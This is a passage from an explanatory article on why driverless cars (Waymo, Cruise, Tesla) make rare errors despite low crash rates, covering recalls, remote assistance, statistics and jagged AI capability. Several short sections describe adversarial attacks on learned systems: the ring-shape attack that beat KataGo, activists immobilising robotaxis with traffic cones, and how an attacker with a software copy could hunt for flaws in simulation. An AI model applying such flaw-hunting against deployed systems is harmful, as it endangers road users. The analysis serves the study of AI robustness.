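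NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for drivers who weren't paying attention. The regulator closed the investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall was adequate, because cars with the update had also crashed.

### Failures to see, failures to interpret and engineers' rules

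The table sorts the cases by whether the car had detected the object and by what went wrong afterwards. The last column lists only causes that investigators or companies have described.

| Case | Object detected? | Main error | Known part played by rules or maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | Yes | Label and predicted path | Erased earlier positions, made no provision for crossing away from a crosswalk, delayed braking |
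| Cruise, bus | Yes | Predicted path | Not published |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Yes | Predicted path | Not published |
| Waymo, pole | Yes | Estimate of harm | Missing road edge on the map |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear, probably varied | Detection or response | Not published |
| Cruise, pedestrian | Yes, then mostly lost | Type of collision | Pulled over after a supposed side collision |
| Tesla, emergency vehicles | Unclear, probably varied | Detection or response | Disregarded many stationary radar echoes |

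Only the collisions with chains and some of the Tesla crashes are likely to have been simple failures of detection. Better sensors would have done little to prevent the collisions with the towed pickup and the bus, because the cars had already detected both.

Two later Waymo recalls also concern what the car did after detecting something. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars passed stopped school buses because of features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop.

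The Tempe crash is a poor analogy for KataGo's trouble with rings. Uber's engineers could find and replace the rule that erased an object's earlier positions, but KataGo learned its mistake through self-play, and nobody has located it in the network. Uber's unstable labels may also have come from a learned network, but they did so much damage because of how the surrounding software used them.

Hand-written rules can fail in the same way as learned shortcuts. Pedestrians mostly cross at crosswalks, so software that expects them only there will usually be right. An engineer can write that assumption into a program as easily as a network can learn it from data, but engineers can find a written assumption by reading the program, before anyone gets hurt.

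The bus and the towed pickup may be closer to the Go case. Developers often train the prediction stage on recorded traffic, which contains few pickups towed backwards at an angle, just as KataGo's games contained few large rings. But neither Cruise nor Waymo has said publicly whether a network or a written rule made the wrong prediction. Waymo's cars also met the pickup by chance after millions of miles, not because an adversary led them to it.

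## Why driving errors return after software fixes

Waymo has several times corrected its software after a mistake, and its cars have later made what looks like the same mistake. A fix usually removes one cause of an error, but the same error can have other causes. Waymo also keeps expanding to new cities and new kinds of road, where its cars meet situations its engineers haven't dealt with yet.

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, entered flooded roads, drove into closed freeway lanes, and blocked junctions during a power cut. The school-bus and freeway errors continued after software fixes.

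### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a US school bus is letting children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On most roads, traffic in both directions has to wait until the arm folds back.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

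School districts had recorded many cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. The Austin district had documented 19 since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). In one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

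Waymo blamed an interaction between two parts of its software. Its cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all its cars so that waiting for a school bus took priority. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

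Waymo said the behaviour began with the August release and dated the first known case to 22 September. But Atlanta's schools had been reporting violations since May, so at least one other cause must have existed before the release.

Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel times, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 by late January.

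### What the remote staff did

A remote worker's mistake led to one of the later violations, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

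The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Several human drivers passed the bus while the car waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car also drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed in total, and nobody was hurt.

The November update did not prevent this error. It stopped cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way, but this car drove on because a human agent had wrongly answered "No" to its question. The software had already stopped the car to ask, and the car would have done better to stay there until the bus's arms folded back. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

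Nobody outside Waymo and the agencies knows how often this happened. Almost six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance at school buses and to supply video of any case that involved it. The answers are not public.

### The inquiry of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

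The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars, but the query covers 2,895. The lower number can't include all of Waymo's fifth-generation cars, because another recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 of those. It may be the number of cars from the December recall that were still in service, which would mean that Waymo had retired 172 of them, but NHTSA has not confirmed this.

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards. Austin's figures suggest some improvement, with 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four more in the next two, although those two months included the winter holidays. NHTSA's total would make the fix easier to assess, but the agency treats it as confidential, according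 to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove into it.

Waymo has not explained why the car didn't stop. Slowing down is the right response to shallow water, which is far more common than deep water. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the water's surface, not its depth. A person who can't tell how deep the water is can look for a stalled car or a submerged kerb, or turn round.

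The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads when those roads were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. These restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the permanent one in an amended report.

The restrictions did not stop Waymo's cars from entering flooded streets, and in May the company paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report includes no permanent remedy. In November, *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, still described Waymo as working on one.

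### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in spring 2026.

Six of these were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including some to help its cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

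Waymo stopped its freeway rides the next day. Its new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway rides on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.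 Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

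In December 2025 a fire cut the power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked the streets. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. The site compiles other outlets' reporting, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

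A queue like this can build up quickly. For illustration, suppose the staff can answer 120 requests a minute and normally get 40. If a power cut raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost seven minutes to reach the front. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because the car would get its answer within seconds.

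Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should reduce requests, but only another large power cut would test it properly. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, when there was presumably no power cut.

### One error with several causes

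The school-bus violations all look the same to a child getting off a bus, but they have different causes. A car can fail to detect the flashing lights, wrongly predict what the bus will do, give another rule priority, or get a wrong answer from a remote worker. Fixing one of these causes leaves the others in place.

The freeway cases are similar. A closure may consist of a sign at a ramp, a row of cones, or a patrol car driving slowly across several lanes. People understand that all of these mean "keep out", even if they have never seen that particular arrangement. Software that handles them separately needs a separate repair for each. Waymo has not said whether the November closure resembled those in May, so it is unclear whether the old repair was incomplete or the cars met a variant it didn't cover.

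KataGo had the same trouble with rings of stones. After its developers trained it on the shapes that had beaten it, new adversaries won with other shapes. Waymo's cars encounter the remaining variants of a difficult situation by chance in traffic, not because an adversary searches for them.

A software update can also create an error. The school-bus problem that Waymo fixed in November 2025 had begun with an update three months earlier. The prediction change may well have improved the cars' driving elsewhere, and the rule about priority vehicles had worked until then. Engineers have to test each change against everything else the car does, including situations so rare that they have few recordings of them.

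### Estimating how many kinds of error remain

It is possible to estimate how often a fleet will make errors it has not made yet, even though nobody can list those errors. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and that 300 of the incidents are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then roughly

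kinds seen exactly once / all incidents = 300 / 1,000 = 30 per cent

If an incident chosen at random from the 1,000 had happened last, it would have been new only if none of the other 999 were of its kind. This is true of 300 of the 1,000, so the chance is 30 per cent. The next incident should have about the same chance of being new, provided that conditions stay the same.

A company that perfectly fixed every kind of error in this log would therefore still have about 30 per cent as many incidents as before. How quickly it could eliminate the rest depends on how rare those errors are. The table compares two invented cases in which a fleet drives two million miles a week and the company permanently fixes each kind of error the first time it occurs.

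| | 1,000 kinds, each once in 100 million miles | 10,000 kinds, each once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per week at the start | 20 | 20 |
| After one year | 7 | 18 |
| After two years | 2.5 | 16 |

The two fleets look identical at first, but within a year the first encounters most of its kinds of problem, while the second encounters only about a tenth of its own. Doubling the number of cars would reveal problems sooner in both fleets, but it would also double weekly incidents until the repairs caught up.

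The estimate assumes that incidents are independent, but seven Waymo cars with the same software entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. The Austin incident of 12 January was a repeat if all cases of passing a stopped school bus count as one kind, but it may have been new if cases that followed a wrong answer from remote staff count as a separate kind.

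Some kinds of driving error are very specific. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a second recall, for errors at junctions where a person directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo had finished the software update on 6 November.

Waymo could calculate the Good–Turing estimate from its own records. Outsiders can't, because companies don't publish complete logs sorted by cause.

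### New cities and new roads

The estimate also assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, but Waymo's conditions have changed. Waymo offered rides in five cities in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). A year later it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

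Moving even a small part of a fleet can greatly change how often the fleet encounters a rare situation. Suppose a car in a dry city encounters a flooded road once in 50 million miles, and a car in a city with frequent storms encounters one once in a million. If a company that drives only in the dry city moves a tenth of its driving to the stormy one, its fleet's average rises nearly sixfold, from 0.02 to about 0.12 flooded roads per million miles, an increase the company could hardly have predicted from its old driving log.

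Errors also return when the cars start using new kinds of road. Shortly before Waymo opened its freeway service, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described the Atlanta school-bus incident as an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Her colleague Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (both quoted in Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway driving is simple because there are no junctions and hardly any pedestrians. The closures and police operations that make it hard are rare, so the cars had encountered few of them when the service began.

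### Keeping cars away from the problem

Waymo's quickest remedy for both floods and freeways was to narrow the operating domain. The number of times its cars drive into deep water depends on two things:

floods entered per mile = floods met per mile × chance of driving into a flood once there

Weather rules and map changes can reduce the first factor within hours, and keeping a car out of conditions where its software is unsafe is the responsible choice. But these measures don't change the second factor, so a car that meets a flood nobody forecast will behave as the car in San Antonio did.

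Some situations are also hard to avoid. A company can keep its cars off freeways, but it can't know when the power will fail. Waymo could have avoided most school buses by stopping service at school travel times, as Austin asked, but that would have meant shutting down for more than eight hours every school day.

Restrictions also slow learning, because cars that never encounter floods record no new data about them. Waymo has partly avoided this problem by continuing to test on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel.

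### Whether more data will be enough

Developers argue that they can close these gaps with more driving, better simulation and larger models. Waymo can correct every car after one makes a mistake, whereas human drivers usually learn only from their own mistakes. Its engineers identified the school-bus problem in October 2025 and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November.

Simulation lets developers learn more from each incident. They can replay a recorded encounter with a school bus thousands of times, each time moving the bus, changing the light or hiding the stop arm behind a lorry. Newer simulators can also generate scenes that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's examples included a tornado and a flooded neighbourhood.

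Two months later, the car in San Antonio drove into water it had already detected. This doesn't show that generated floods are useless, and Waymo may not yet have trained its cars on them. But the car needed to decide better what to do after detecting the water. A simulated flood helps with that only if the simulator also gets the depth and its effects right, or if an engineer has specified that the car must stop. Generated scenes would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin unless the tests also covered mistakes by remote staff.

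Developers also have evidence that larger models drive better. In 2025 Waymo researchers trained models of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving. The models' errors in predicting and planning movement followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power reduced the error by the same proportion. This makes progress predictable, but large improvements require far more computing. If each doubling cut the error by 7 per cent, for example, halving it would take about ten doublings, or roughly 1,000 times as much computing. The power law also describes average error over recorded driving, which contains very few floods.

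Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubts that more data will solve the problem. She argues that neural networks match sensor data to patterns in their training data and can't reason about a situation that fits none of them, so more data would add patterns but not judgement under uncertainty. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, makes a related point about unusual situations on ordinary streets. A driver whose road is blocked may have to break a traffic rule to get out, and people decide when this is acceptable by understanding what is happening around them.

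In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in about four and a half years, and that he was determined the boy would not need one. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers only in June 2025, in a small number of cars, each with an employee on board.

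Cummings told a US Senate committee in 2016 that self-driving technology was not ready for wide use and that somebody would certainly die in connection with it. The fatal crash in Tempe happened two years later. Her prediction was safer than Musk's because almost any new form of transport eventually causes a death.

In January 2018, Brooks made the riskier prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has objected that these services still depend on remote workers, and the Austin incident supports him. But those workers mostly answer questions and the cars do the driving, so his prediction was still too pessimistic. He also predicted that a more limited kind of driverless taxi would not reach 50 of the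 100 largest US cities before 2028. That may well prove right, since Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026.

The developers were wrong about when driverless taxis would arrive, and Brooks misjudged how long a useful service would take. Their mistakes don't show whether more data will eventually deal with the rare cases. A company can run a taxi service across a city while its cars still make new kinds of mistake, because it can restrict where they go, keep people on call and repair errors as they appear.

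The critics' best evidence is the freeway record. After 13 incursions into freeway closures, Waymo knew of two causes, stopped the service for more than a month and updated every car, but its cars still entered another closure within five months. The developers can point to the school bus record if NHTSA confirms that Waymo's cars have hardly passed any stopped buses since March 2026. That would mean the repairs eventually worked, although they took more than one attempt and children were getting on and off the buses in the meantime.

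## How the errors fit with a low average crash rate

Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than human drivers, but they make mistakes that an attentive driver would hardly ever make. Most human crashes happen in ordinary traffic, which the cars handle very well. The cars' strange mistakes mostly happen in situations too rare to raise their average crash rate much, and many cause no crash.

Multiplying how often each kind of situation occurs by the chance of a crash when it does, then adding up the results, gives the overall crash rate. The table gives made-up numbers for 100 million miles of driving.

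| Situation | Times it occurs | Crashes, human drivers | Crashes, driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conflicts, such as a car braking ahead | 10 million | 400 (1 in 25,000) | 100 (1 in 100,000) |
| Odd situations, such as a pickup towed backwards | 1,000 | 1 (1 in 1,000) | 20 (1 in 50) |
| Total | | 401 | 120 |

In unusual situations, these driverless cars are 20 times as likely to crash as human drivers, but they have 70 per cent fewer crashes overall.

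People crash in ordinary traffic mainly because they look away, drink or drive too fast. Eric Teoh, a statistician who has studied Waymo's record, points out in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the company's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as he knows, don't speed.

Crash rates also leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or that block an ambulance. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video". That is good advice about crashes, but crash data can't show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do. Several human drivers also did so in the Austin incident of January 2026.

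### Waymo's newest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The table shows the main types of crash with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
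|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death.

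The last figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo's numbers imply three, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. With a count of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as small as 85 per cent or as large as 99. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives a much narrower range, about 79 to 85 per cent.

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company. The most recent, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Journal reviewers have not checked the newer totals separately, but Waymo publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

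The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a study, not yet peer-reviewed, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the regulator on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police after only 159 of these crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

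Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own result. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. For collisions with cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but this came from three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to show whether Waymo did better or worse than people. None of the three researchers works for Waymo, though they had to rely on its mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies.

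Waymo's cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues found two such crashes, and 13 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

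Driverless cars may be hit from behind partly because they brake unexpectedly. After a crash in Denver in August 2026, two drivers blamed a Waymo for stopping suddenly. The company said it had stopped for a pedestrian, and police cited one of the drivers for following too closely (Westword, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026). Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still at impact, and saw no sign of a bias from their driving style. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit, so this doesn't rule out sudden braking as a cause. Even if Waymo's cars do cause some of these crashes by braking, they don't seem to be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues estimated that their rate was 40 per cent lower, with an interval that just includes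 no difference.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

These results apply only to Waymo. American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the other companies in its study gave no driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 of the 159 crashes and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, had 10, but we can't calculate their crash rates without the mileage.

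An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), did find some mileage for Cruise in filings with the state of California. It compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers', and Cruise's was much higher. Waymo and Cruise had each driven only about a million miles or less, and the crash counts included very minor contacts. Still, driverless cars evidently don't always have low crash rates.

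Tesla reported in October 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that the total leaves out miles with a safety monitor on board. Even with no injuries in 3.11 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 0.96 injuries per million miles, higher than Waymo's 0.67.

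Tesla's cars also drive under much easier conditions. In 43 crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). An earlier calculation in Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* was far less favourable. It counted nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, all with a monitor in the car. Nine crashes are a small sample, and the ratio depends heavily on how many minor human crashes are included. Neither figure is enough to rank Tesla against Waymo.

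### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where its cars drive. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because no suitable mileage data exist, and Waymo's cities had no appreciable snow. Because the comparison excludes freeways, it also doesn't count any crashes that happened when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes.

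The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so it is a fair measure of the driving that the cars replace but a low standard for good driving. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. If it were half the average, Waymo's injury rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs, and the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated would be 37 per cent lower.

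Newer cars have better safety equipment, which might explain some of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Several of the study's authors, including Trent Victor, work for Waymo.

Because people don't report all their crashes, Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, using the regulator's estimate that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74 per cent below it instead of 82 per cent.

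About half the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimated that this accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured somebody. That share was 28 per cent for driverless cars and 66 per cent for human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car had someone in it. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This answers the objection well for the crash rate, but less well for how often passengers get hurt.

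Remote staff also contribute to the low rate. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo said that its staff had never driven a car remotely and only gave advice that the software could reject (UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026)). The crash rate therefore measures the combined effect of the cars, the staff and the limits on where the cars may go. This is the right measure for a pedestrian, but it is weaker evidence of how well the software would cope by itself.

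### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r, its chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5 per cent when

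m = −ln 0.05 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock thought that test fleets would need decades to drive that far. Waymo's fleet now drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers 275 million in about 16 months. It passed that total in July 2026 and has probably driven about 350 million miles by now. Tesla's 3.11 million miles are about 1 per cent of the distance needed.

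Waymo has not met the condition, however, because three people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco and Arizona, human drivers hit a Waymo from behind, and in Dallas a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the human rate also includes deaths from crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so leaving these three out would make the comparison unfair.

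With three deaths, the 3.00 in the formula becomes 7.75, and the fleet needs 711 million miles. This requirement is probably too strict, because the figure of 1.09 counts deaths, while Waymo's three are cars involved in fatal crashes, and one fatal crash often involves several cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Using that rate, the fleet needs about 350 million miles with three crashes, which is roughly what it has driven. A fourth crash would raise the requirement to about 415 million. When Waymo released its June figures, it said it did not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

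Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take five billion miles of driving to show a rate 20 per cent below the human one. Waymo's fleet would need 24 years to drive that far at its present pace.

All these calculations assume that the fleet stays the same. A safety researcher makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, and adds that the calculation is still useful for exposing claims with far too little evidence. Waymo is constantly changing its software, vehicles and cities. Miles driven before the release that caused the school-bus errors could not have revealed those errors.

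### The same error in every car

Waymo's cars run the same software, so their failures are correlated. An error in one car is likely to recur in any other that meets the same situation, as happened with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

Correlation between failures can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one car fails per day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If instead all the failures have one shared trigger, which occurs on one day in 3,000, the average is still one failure per day, but all 3,000 cars fail on the day the trigger occurs.

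Real fleets lie between these extremes. When seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on one day, the rest of the fleet was elsewhere. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, since many people drive drunk on the same holiday or skid on the same ice.

Waymo's confidence intervals for crash rates treat crashes as independent, as such intervals normally do. This assumption probably matters little for Waymo's injury crashes so far, since other drivers' mistakes led to many of them. It matters more for severe events that haven't happened yet. A fault that needs an unusual trigger, such as a citywide power cut or a bad map update, could stay hidden for hundreds of millions of miles and then affect hundreds of cars in an hour.

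### Roads seldom contain an opponent

KataGo also plays very well on average but badly in the worst case. Large rings are too rare in ordinary games to affect its rating much, but the adversary made them appear in nearly every game.

On the road, traffic and weather mostly determine how often a car meets a situation it handles badly. In the invented table, odd situations occur once in 100,000 miles. Someone who could stage them at will would cause a crash in about one attempt in 50.

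Such people are rare, but they exist. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a human supervisor on board. In the only case where the Waymo would have run into the vehicle ahead, the other driver had cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which takes even less practice than a ring attack.

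Finding a dangerous flaw in this way would be much harder than it was in Go. The adversary could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it could lose games without consequence. An attacker on the road has no copy of Waymo's software and risks injury or arrest with every attempt. The cars also record what happened and may run a new release the next month. If somebody did obtain a copy and could test it in a simulator, most of these obstacles would disappear, and the fleet's crash record would not help predict the result.

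## Whether larger and more general models fail in the same way

Newer AI models avoid many of the mistakes that earlier ones made on problems people find easy, sometimes within months of a test's release. They still fail at other such problems. Making a model larger also doesn't reliably protect it against an opponent who searches for its mistakes.

### Jagged capability

Researchers call a model's abilities jagged when it does some hard tasks well but fails at others that look no harder. The economist Joshua Gans credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after giving GPT-4 to management consultants. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on most tasks, but on one that seemed similar, those who used it were 19 percentage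 points less likely to reach the right answer.

Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that even a model with high average quality is hard to work with if people can't tell where it is unreliable. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If one makes all its mistakes on questions about dates, the user needs to check only those answers, but if the other's mistakes follow no pattern the user can recognise, the user has to check every answer.

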